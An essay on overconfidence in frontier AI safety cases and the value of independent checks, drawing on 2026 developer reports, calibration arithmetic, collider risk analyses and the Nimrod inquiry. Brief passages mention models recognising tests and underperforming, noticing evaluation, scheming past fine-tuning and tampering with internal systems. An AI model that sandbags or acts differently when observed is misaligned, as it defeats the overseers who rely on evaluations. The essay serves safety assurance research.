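# Overconfidence in AI safety cases and the role of independent verification

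## What a safety case is and what it means to be overconfident in one

A safety case is a structured argument that draws on evidence to show why a particular system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British regulators have long expected one from companies that run nuclear plants or offshore oil platforms, and the practice has spread to aviation, railways, defence equipment and self-driving cars. Since 2024, developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have started to adopt it. Some write documents they call safety cases, while others publish risk reports, which are less strictly structured but serve much the same purpose.

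Overconfidence in a safety case means placing more trust in its conclusion than the evidence and the checks on that evidence justify. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) notes that critics in other industries have long said that safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because adequate ones are very hard to write and to review.

The same paper breaks a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope, or the conditions under which all this holds. The arguments distinguish a safety case from a collection of test results. The statement "We ran the best available tests" becomes part of a safety case only when someone explains why the results mean that the risk is acceptable. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and its author has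 to convince the reader otherwise.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out in detail how a developer might argue that an AI model cannot give serious help with cyberattacks. A simplified version of that argument is enough to show the parts of a safety case.

The top-level claim is that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test that directly, so the author breaks it into more specific sub-claims. One way to do this is decomposition, which means listing the ways the model could cause harm and addressing each. Goemans and colleagues describe each of these as a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. For instance, the model might let a technically minded non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as skilfully as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Goemans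 and colleagues deliberately choose the easiest scenarios, because a model that doesn't help with those is unlikely to help much with harder ones.

The other kind of step is substitution. A developer cannot let a model loose on a real power grid, so it sets proxy tasks instead, typically "capture the flag" exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer. The claim about real attacks turns into a claim about scores on these exercises, and test results can settle that one. (Results have to do this work because, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out, developers cannot prove a model's behaviour by analysis and must observe it.)

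A low score on a capability test may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, therefore want the model to fail even after fine-tuning, or extra training, on demonstrations of the same tasks. They also require that fine-tuning be a reliable way to bring out this kind of ability, that the model stay incapable throughout the deployment, and that the testers be roughly as inventive as the people who will later try to misuse the model. They concede that the last condition is hard to justify, since outsiders may surround the model with software that the testers never thought of.

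Each of these worries is a defeater, a specific reason a step in the argument may fail. A good safety case lists the defeaters to its own argument.

| Part | In the cyber example | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | The listed scenarios cover the ways in which the model could help an attacker | An attack of a new kind is missing from the list |
| Sub-claim | The model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level | The model gains ability after release, for example through better tools |
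| Substitution | Failure on the proxy tasks means failure in real attacks | The tasks leave out something that real attackers rely on |
| Evidence | Scores stay below the apprentice baseline after fine-tuning | Weak elicitation, or a model that recognises the test and underperforms |

Goemans and colleagues offer no test for new kinds of attack, which is reasonable enough, since nobody can write a task for an attack nobody has imagined. They ask instead for monitoring after release and a commitment to revise the case if a problem is found.

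Developers could make the argument in the cyber example about the models of 2024, but it no longer fits the strongest ones. According to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), defenders used its Claude models to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) put OpenAI's models at the level that the company labels critical. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reaches the public with classifiers that block high-risk cyber requests. Developers have therefore moved from what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument to a control argument, which is that the model could do the harm but the safeguards prevent it. Clymer and colleagues expected this change as models improved, followed by arguments that a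 model is trustworthy and eventually by reliance on the judgment of AI advisers. A control argument needs everything that the cyber example needs, plus evidence that nobody can get round the safeguards.

### From oil platforms to AI models

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Elsewhere, assurance mostly meant following a regulator's design rules. A run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a company could obey every rule without asking what might go wrong with its own plant. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, recount how Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform led to a formal requirement for safety cases offshore. They also report that the Ministry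 of Defence made safety cases part of its procurement from 1996 and later extended them to military aircraft.

Cullen thought a safety case should first assure the operators themselves that they had been thorough, and only secondarily satisfy the regulator. Practice has not always matched this, and the inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft found a safety case that had become a box-ticking exercise. There is also little hard evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly believe in them. Their belief is some evidence, though weaker because they also write the safety cases.

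The use of safety cases for frontier AI began in March 2024 with the framework by Clymer and colleagues. Buhl and colleagues followed in October, the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme that same year, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies. Safety engineers have had reservations. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers adopted the name but dropped much of the method. In aviation, they argue, an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and test flights are one step among many. AI developers tend to build the model first and then argue for its release on the ground that tests found nothing bad. Engineers call a case that merely confirms a decision "paper safety".

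### Safety cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

On 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI does not claim that this documentation already amounts to a safety case. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines also leave out internal and external deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

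By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to the public.

Safety cases involve three roles. The author, normally the developer, writes the case. A reviewer inside or outside the company looks for faults in it, and a decision-maker, such as a board or a regulator, decides whether the system may go ahead. One body sometimes holds two roles, as when a regulator both reviews and decides. The journalist 卜淑情 described how OpenAI fills these roles in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After the training team writes its case, another team member looks for gaps, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report that the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then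 review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors are to get enough access to check whether the case is sound. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has also signed up four outside assessors, whose first work OpenAI says complements its safety cases.

Anthropic publishes risk reports instead, and has committed to one every three to six months. Its August report, *Risk Report* (2026), still resembles a safety case. The table of contents is largely a list of numbered claims and sub-claims, each with wording such as "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and the section on limitations includes several clear defeaters. One is that models may notice they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

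### Three things that go by the name of overconfidence

"Overconfidence" can mean believing a conclusion too firmly, stating it more firmly than one believes it, or acting on an argument one knows to be weak. These problems need separate treatment because a fix for one may not help with the others.

Overconfidence is an honest mistake. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that filters meant to block exchanges about biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms its outside contractors used. This affected about 50,000 contractors and some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic discovered the gap only after publishing its previous report in February, so for that traffic its staff were trusting a safeguard that was not running. A later search of the exchanges found no clearly worrying misuse, but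 that doesn't make the earlier confidence warranted. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible", and added that other problems of the same kind, still unknown to it, now seemed more probable.

A developer that states a conclusion more firmly than it believes it is not being candid, and an outsider who has only the published text can hardly detect this. In an unusual attempt to check for it, Anthropic gave an instance of its own model, Claude Mythos 5, access to internal messages, confidential documents and source code, and had it review the report's section on misaligned models. According to Clubic, the model found no statement that it thought Anthropic knew to be false, though it judged one passage more reassuring than the facts supported. If the model was right, Anthropic reported its belief faithfully in that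 passage, but the belief itself was too optimistic. A developer's own model is hardly an impartial reviewer of a report on the dangers of that developer's models. Still, comparing the text with the internal record is the right way to test whether a developer has overstated what it believes.

A company can act on a weak argument even when nobody is mistaken or exaggerating. Nathan Calvin, whose complaints Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. A company without such a commitment could publish an honest account of its doubts and carry on regardless. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model. OpenAI did pause its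 largest planned reinforcement learning run in August. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it later pointed out that it made this sacrifice without knowing whether its competitors held to comparable standards.

It is debatable whether acting on a weak argument counts as overconfidence. A decision-maker may judge that the benefits justify a poorly understood risk, and Goemans and colleagues deliberately leave the question of how much risk is acceptable outside the safety case. Acting on a weak argument becomes overconfidence when the decision-maker cites the safety case as the reason for going ahead, as though the argument were strong.

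### Calibration, and why catastrophes defeat it

The usual test for overconfidence is calibration, or how closely someone's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days she gives a 70 percent chance of rain. If it rains on only half of those days, she is overconfident. This test requires many forecasts with known outcomes.

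A record of deployments without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk estimate in a frontier AI safety case is right. As an example of an acceptable threshold, Clymer and colleagues suggest a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe over the period of a deployment. Suppose a developer claims to meet it, but the true risk is 1 percent. The chance of getting through *n* deployments without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the risk in each one. After twenty deployments, that chance is about 98 percent if the risk is 0.1 percent and about 82 percent if it is 1 percent, so a clean record only slightly favors the developer's claim. Ruling out a risk above 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 deployments without a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues sketch a stricter threshold, one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more,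 which would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. These calculations also assume that every deployment carries the same risk. Because each new model differs from the last, a clean record is even weaker evidence than they suggest.

Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical thresholds because nobody can yet evaluate them reliably and because a number would suggest a rigour that the field does not have. That is a fair point, but no one can score "very unlikely" against events until its author says what range of probabilities it covers.

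Developers can measure their calibration on the lower-level claims in a safety case. A developer can predict that a model will stay below a baseline under a new elicitation method, or that a monitor will catch nine in ten planted attacks, and then test the prediction. Frequent wrong predictions would be a good reason to distrust the top-level claim. Accurate predictions are less informative, because they don't test whether results on proxy tasks carry over to the real world.

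Revisions to risk ratings can also be a sign of overconfidence. Besides the change for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's August report raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Both ratings went up, as one would expect if the earlier ones had been too confident. But two revisions are very few, and some of the rise may reflect models that had become more dangerous.

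### Checking the evidence, the reasoning and the decision

Outcomes cannot show whether confidence in a safety case is justified, so that confidence has to come from checks on the case itself. "Verification" can mean checking the evidence, the reasoning or the decision, and passing one of these checks does not imply passing the others.

Checking the evidence means finding out whether the author has described the facts accurately. In the cyber example, a reviewer would rerun the proxy tasks, look at how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, and read the transcripts. Anthropic's filter gap was a failure at this level, and a test request sent through the contractors' platform should have exposed it.

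Checking the reasoning means asking whether the conclusion would follow if all the evidence were sound. For example, Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models. It supports this with four sub-claims, each worded more weakly, as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several modest reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they could not all fail for the same cause. If all four sub-claims depend on the same tests to recognise misalignment, a blind spot in those tests weakens all of them. A reviewer can raise this concern without access to the models. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), evaluators at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, worked from Anthropic's internal report alone, so they could examine mostly its reasoning.

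Checking the decision means finding out what people did with the case, including whether they wrote it before the run began or afterwards, and whether those with a veto saw the dissent report. OpenAI's guidelines provide for an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and a verifier would want to know whether that pause has ever been triggered and what happened next. The decision may also fall outside the case's scope. In the cyber example, a reviewer could confirm every score and inference and still discover that the developer had released the model with new tools attached, in a setting that the case never covered.

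## How the chance of an undetected error limits confidence

A safety case can pass every check and still contain an unnoticed mistake. The chance of such a mistake limits how much anyone should trust the conclusion, however small the reported risk. In *Probing the improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) worked out this limit for catastrophic risks in general. Their main example was the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth.

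Suppose an expert calculates that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Strictly, she has calculated it on the assumption that her argument is sound. A reader who wants the actual probability has to allow for the possibility that it isn't:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

Here P(harm | sound) is the probability of harm if the argument is sound, and P(harm | flawed) is the probability if it contains a serious flaw. In the example that Ord and colleagues give, the argument looks very solid, so the reader puts the chance of a serious flaw at only one in a thousand, and the chance of a catastrophe given such a flaw at one in a thousand too. The second term of the sum is then one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure. Nearly all the risk comes from a possible mistake by the expert, so refining the expert's calculation would hardly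 change the total. An expert who declares the catastrophe impossible has the same problem, because that only sets P(harm | sound) to zero.

Extra uncertainty can lower a middling probability as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can hardly go lower, so nearly any allowance for error raises it. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. This reply doesn't help a developer whose model has known dangerous abilities, because there the mechanism is plausible. Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and readers should take the one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10 percent raises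 the estimate to about one in ten million.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues estimated P(flawed) starting from retraction rates. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers, but a statistical model suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since journals retract a paper only when somebody notices the flaw.

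To estimate how often people make mistakes in plain arithmetic, Ord and colleagues looked at hospitals, where staff get 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on them. Risk analysts are probably more careful and have more time, so the estimate for them is about one mistake per thousand simple calculations. Published work is not obviously better, since about 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly of rounding and transcription.

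An argument can also fail because its model leaves something out or because the theory behind it is wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, and his theory had no place for radioactive heating, which nobody had yet discovered. An argument is sound only if the theory, the model and the calculation all hold up, so

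P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

In a cyber safety case like the one Goemans and colleagues sketch, the theory might be that fine-tuning brings out whatever abilities an AI system has, the model would be the list of attack scenarios, and the calculation would be the scoring of the proxy tasks. A reviewer who rescores the tasks has checked only the calculation.

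These error rates are a rough guide at best. Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on mistakes in risk assessments, and a medical journal article is very different from a safety case.

### The collider cases

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven opened, some people worried that it might produce "strange matter" that would convert the planet into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in it. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the analysis's upper limit on the risk.

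Tegmark and Bostrom later found a flaw in the safety argument, when the collider had already been running for five years. Even if planets were often destroyed this way, any observers would still be living on one that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it appears. After correcting the mistake, they still found a risk of less than one in a trillion per year. Conclusions often hold despite a flaw in the argument, which is why P(harm | flawed) can be far below one.

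Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN would create black holes that could destroy the Earth. In 2008, Giddings and Mangano responded with three arguments, each designed to hold if the previous one failed. They first argued that several different physical theories imply that any black holes would evaporate at once. If the black holes were stable, they would probably also keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have shown whether they were dangerous. If they were stable but lost their charge, they would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it, or would long ago have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

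Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability of disaster, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano gave odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. That figure can only be the probability of disaster assuming the physics is right. The chance that a physicist has misunderstood something is dozens of orders of magnitude larger.

Ord and colleagues then asked what one would have to believe to accept the risk. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would tolerate, say, 1,000 expected deaths, then P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed) has to stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, which they thought generous, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They pointed out that nobody had argued for any particular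 value, without claiming that the true value was higher, and concluded that the safety report should not be the last word. A physicist might well reply that most conceivable errors in the report have no bearing on whether black holes would destroy the Earth, so 0.15 percent is easy to meet. That may be right, but the safety report did not make that argument.

### What a clean check adds

Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently, and that a "red" team of devil's advocates argue against the "blue" team making the assessment. They think such methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. The size of the reduction depends on how likely the checkers are to find a flaw.

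Let *f* be the chance, before any check, that an argument contains a serious flaw. Let *d* be the detection probability, the chance that the check would find the flaw if there were one. Suppose also that the check never raises a false alarm. An argument can then come through clean in two ways. Either it is sound, which has probability 1 − *f*, or it is flawed and the check missed the flaw, which has probability *f*(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *fd*, so the chance that an argument with a clean check is nevertheless flawed is

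P(flawed | clean check) = *f*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *fd*)

The same result is easier to use as odds. Each clean check multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − *d*, where *d* is the share of flaws the check finds. A clean result from a check that finds half of all flaws halves the odds, and one from a check that finds nine in ten cuts them to a tenth.

The table starts from a 20 percent chance of a serious flaw. It then puts the result into the formula for P(harm), assuming a risk of one in a million if the argument is sound and one in a hundred if it is flawed. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real safety case.

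| Checks, all clean | Chance of a remaining flaw | P(harm) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 2.0 × 10⁻³ (1 in 500) |
| One with *d* = 0.5 | 0.11 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ (1 in 900) |
| One with *d* = 0.9 | 0.024 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 4,100) |
| Two independent, each with *d* = 0.5 | 0.059 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 1,700) |
| Two with *d* = 0.5 that miss the same flaws | 0.11 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ (1 in 900) |

If nobody looked for errors, *d* = 0 and the formula returns *f*. A developer's report that no one has found a fault in its safety case therefore gives no reason for confidence unless someone was in a position to find one. The same is true if the check was so lenient that any argument would pass it.

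Even with the good check in the table, the risk is about 240 times higher than the author's figure of one in a million. To make the two parts of the formula equal, a single check would have to catch all but about 4 in every 10,000 serious flaws, or a dozen independent checks would each have to catch half.

The result depends little on the pessimistic starting point. With *f* at 0.3 percent, the figure for the 30-step collider argument, P(harm) with no check is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, some thirty times the author's estimate. The result is much more sensitive to P(harm | flawed), the hardest input to estimate. If one in a hundred is ten times too high, every figure in the last column falls to roughly a tenth. The correction also matters less when the author makes a weaker safety claim. For a developer that claims only to meet the 0.1 percent threshold that Clymer and colleagues suggest, the unchecked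 total would be 0.28 percent, which is nearly three times the claim rather than two thousand times.

A check also has no single detection probability, because it may be good at finding one kind of flaw and useless for another. Suppose the 20 percent chance of a flaw is split equally between the evidence and the reasoning, and no reviewer finds a flaw. The first reviewer reruns every test, which would catch nine in ten evidence flaws, but never looks at the reasoning. The chance of a flaw is then 12 percent. A second reviewer who does the same job equally well lowers it only to 11 percent. If the second reviewer checked the reasoning instead, with the same success rate, it would fall to 2.4 percent.

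### Whether separate efforts fail separately

The last two rows of the table differ in whether the two checks fail independently. Software engineers once built a method, N-version programming, on the assumption that work done by different people will fail independently. Several teams write the same program from the same specification, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two given versions will fail together on only one input in a million.

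In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. A likely reason is that people find the same parts of a problem difficult, so they make mistakes in the same places even when they work apart.

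Knight and Leveson presented the result in July 1985. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked it, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of misdescribing the work. The experiment covered only one program, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other software, let alone to reviews of safety cases. But one clear counterexample was enough to disprove the assumption that versions fail independently, because the method's promised reliability depended on that assumption holding as a general rule. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA added that no experiment can show that versions fail independently at very high levels of reliability, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify assuming it.

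The value of a second check therefore depends on how many of the flaws missed by the first it would catch. In the table, two independent checks leave a 5.9 percent chance of a flaw. If the second catches only a quarter of what the first missed, the chance is 8.6 percent. Evaluators from two organisations who run the same public tasks with the same elicitation methods may well be closer to the second case than to independence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give similar advice about evidence in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. After a run of successful tests, another success is expected and adds little confidence. Better evidence would be a success that is unlikely unless the claim is true, such as a successful analysis of the code itself.

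### How doubt builds up along a chain of claims

Independent checks on the same claim reduce doubt about it, but doubt accumulates when a conclusion depends on several claims all being true. If a top-level claim requires ten sub-claims and each has a 0.99 chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, provided they are independent. If they tend to be true or false together, it could be as high as 0.99. Whatever the dependence, it is at least 0.90, which is 1 minus the sum of the ten doubts of 0.01.

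Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on part of the cyber misuse case by Goemans and colleagues. They turned the promise to monitor for new kinds of attack after release into a specific claim, that the developer would detect such an attack and take the AI offline within seven days. This requires the developer to detect the attack within a day, revise the safety case within the next five, and switch the system off within one more. They gave each of these three stages one number for the strength of its evidence and another for a side-claim, an extra condition that the stage needs, such as that an emergency drill resembled a real emergency. A seventh number covers the condition that no time is lost between stages.

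The confidence values for the seven parts are illustrative and lie between 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying them gives a confidence of 0.17 in the seven-day claim. Adding up the doubts gives 1.5, more than the maximum possible doubt of 1, so by that method the confidence is zero. Confidence of 95 percent in the claim would require about 99.3 percent confidence in each of the seven parts.

The 99.3 percent figure comes from arithmetic and would be the same for any seven-part argument. The content of the parts matters more. Barrett and colleagues point out, for example, that attackers have sometimes gone undetected for many weeks, and that executives might not follow the shutdown protocol when there is pressure to keep the system running. It's hard to imagine what evidence would make anyone 99.3 percent sure that executives would follow it. Barrett and colleagues conjecture that such confidence would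 be very challenging to reach, especially for claims about the future. They add that a full safety case has many more parts than this fragment, and that 95 percent may be too low for the worst harms. They consider it an open question whether any practical method can deliver the confidence that catastrophic risks call for.

They also acknowledge two weaknesses in the calculation. The three stages may share a team and a budget, so they are not really independent. The method also penalises thoroughness, because every extra step an author spells out lowers the score, and a developer could raise its score by leaving its assumptions unstated.

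Barrett and colleagues took both rules from Bloomfield and Rushby, who no longer recommend either for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that multiplying confidences and adding doubts both give very low values, largely regardless of the argument. Their new rules depend on why a claim has several sub-claims. If the sub-claims deal with separate hazards, confidence in the whole claim is an average, weighted by how much of the risk each hazard carries. If they are different lines of evidence for the same thing, the doubts are multiplied. For example, 95 percent confidence from testing and 90 percent from code analysis leave doubts of 5 and 10 percent, which combine to 0.5 percent.

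That last rule requires the two lines of evidence to be independent. Bloomfield and Rushby show that two checks that each give 49 percent confidence give 74 percent together if they are independent. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 49 percent, if the checks overlap completely, to 98 percent, if they don't overlap at all. In the example with testing and code analysis, being only 90 percent sure that the two are adequately diverse lowers the total from 99.5 to 89.5 percent, less than testing alone gives. Bloomfield and Rushby keep the old rules for some kinds of step, and discuss the seven-day claim among these because all three of its stages have to succeed.

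### "Indefeasible" confidence, and the objection that the numbers are guesses

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and assessing safety cases, treats numerical measures as secondary. Its main standard is that confidence should be "indefeasible", a term that Rushby (2020) borrowed from epistemology in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*. Confidence can be indefeasible without being certain. The author must have looked for every credible doubt and answered it so thoroughly that no remaining doubt could change the decision. Minor doubts may stay if the author lists them and shows that the risk they pose is negligible.

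In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, the author writes each step of the safety case so that the sub-claims and the side-claim together logically guarantee the claim above them. If they only make it likely, either the step is a fallacy or a sub-claim is missing. Reviewers then challenge the argument with defeaters, and an unresolved defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the top one. Only a case that passes this review is given a probability. Bloomfield and Rushby justify this order with a study by Graydon and Holloway, who took 12 published methods for calculating confidence, made small changes to the inventors' own examples, and got implausible results from every method. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that those methods used probability to check whether the argument holds together, which should be checked with logic.

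This is a sensible way to work, but the formula of Ord and colleagues still applies, because no argument can fully allow for the chance that it is itself wrong. The judgment that no remaining doubt could change the decision may be mistaken, and the argument ruling out a strange matter disaster presumably looked complete for the five years before Tegmark and Bostrom wrote. Frontier AI adds a further difficulty, since Assurance 2.0 expects near-complete understanding of how a system works. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, judge this infeasible for systems built by machine learning, whose inner workings are opaque. They advise putting as little trust as possible in the AI component and surrounding it with simpler safeguards that engineers can understand.

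The most common objection to assigning probabilities here is that they are guesses, and safety engineers mostly share it. Barrett and colleagues report that 13 of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) took a negative view of numerical methods, and only one took a positive view. Some doubted that a single number could sum up qualitative evidence. One alternative is to count defeaters, so that a case with ten known defeaters, seven of them resolved, scores "7|10". This avoids invented probabilities, but the score doesn't show how much confidence each resolved defeater should add, and an author who searches less thoroughly for defeaters will have fewer to resolve.

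Barrett and colleagues tried to make the guesses more disciplined with a panel of 50 simulated experts, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The experts estimated probabilities over several rounds and saw one another's answers in between. On 100 past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. When asked about the defeaters to the cyber case, it estimated a 67 percent chance that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down and a 19 percent chance that a model would scheme its way past fine-tuning. Repeated runs gave much the same answers, but consistent answers can still be wrong, and fifty copies of one model are likely to share their mistakes. Even the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment, who were different people, shared mistakes. The Metaculus questions are also quite unlike a question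 about scheming models, which nobody can score afterwards.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe how both verbal and numerical estimates have misled decision-makers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted "fair chance" differently, and the misunderstanding contributed to the failure. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on far too precise numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather. Bloomfield and Rushby think numbers are useful for comparing arguments or finding the weakest part of one, but harmful as a substitute for judgment.

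The clean-check formula is safest for that kind of comparison. The 1 in 4,100 in the table is not a credible estimate. But for any starting value of *f*, a clean result leaves less doubt when the check is better at finding flaws, and a second check with the same blind spots as the first adds nothing. The detection probability is also the only input that people can estimate without guessing, by planting known flaws and counting how many the checkers find.

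## Why developers believe their own safety arguments

The people who build a system and write its safety argument are the first to estimate *f*, the chance of a serious flaw before any check. Accident inquiries suggest that their estimates are often far too low. Several factors lead them to underestimate it, and nearly all of these were present in the case of one British military aircraft.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

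On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of 1960s design, refuelled in mid-air before a mission over Afghanistan. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor eleven minutes after refuelling. Fire breached the pressure hull within a minute. The crew turned for Kandahar and began to descend, but the aircraft exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board.

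The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to find out how this could have happened, and he published his review in October 2009. The fire started when fuel, most likely an overflow from the refuelling, touched a pipe that ran at about 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the bay where this happened, and it had no automatic fire suppression. The original design and later modifications had put fuel close to the pipe, so a fire had been possible for decades. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and in November 2004 a duct in the same hot-air system burst on another aircraft. Haddon-Cave thought the burst duct should have been a "wake up call".

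The Nimrod did have a safety case, prepared between 2001 and 2005. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, describes how it was produced. The Ministry of Defence gave the whole job to the aircraft's original manufacturers, who took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and very few people there knew that the document existed. The people responsible signed it off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon, although 40 percent of the risks, including the fatal one, had still not been properly dealt with.

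Haddon-Cave concluded in his review that a competent safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss. Nobody can test that, and he already knew which of the many hazards had killed people. The 40 percent figure is better evidence because anyone in the room could have noticed it that day.

He called safety cases invaluable but recommended that the ministry rename them "risk cases", to direct attention to managing risk instead of assuming safety. The regulator and the armed services would write them in-house, with a major role for front-line crews and engineers, and keep them short and easy to read. He agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety engineers at the University of York, that such a document should argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe.

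### The assumption that the system is safe anyway

Haddon-Cave traced the poor quality of the Nimrod case to a general belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe this can honestly see the safety case as paperwork about a settled question and put little effort into it. Their careless search then finds few hazards, which looks like further proof that the aircraft is safe. An author who starts with too low a value of *f* is therefore unlikely to correct it through their own work.

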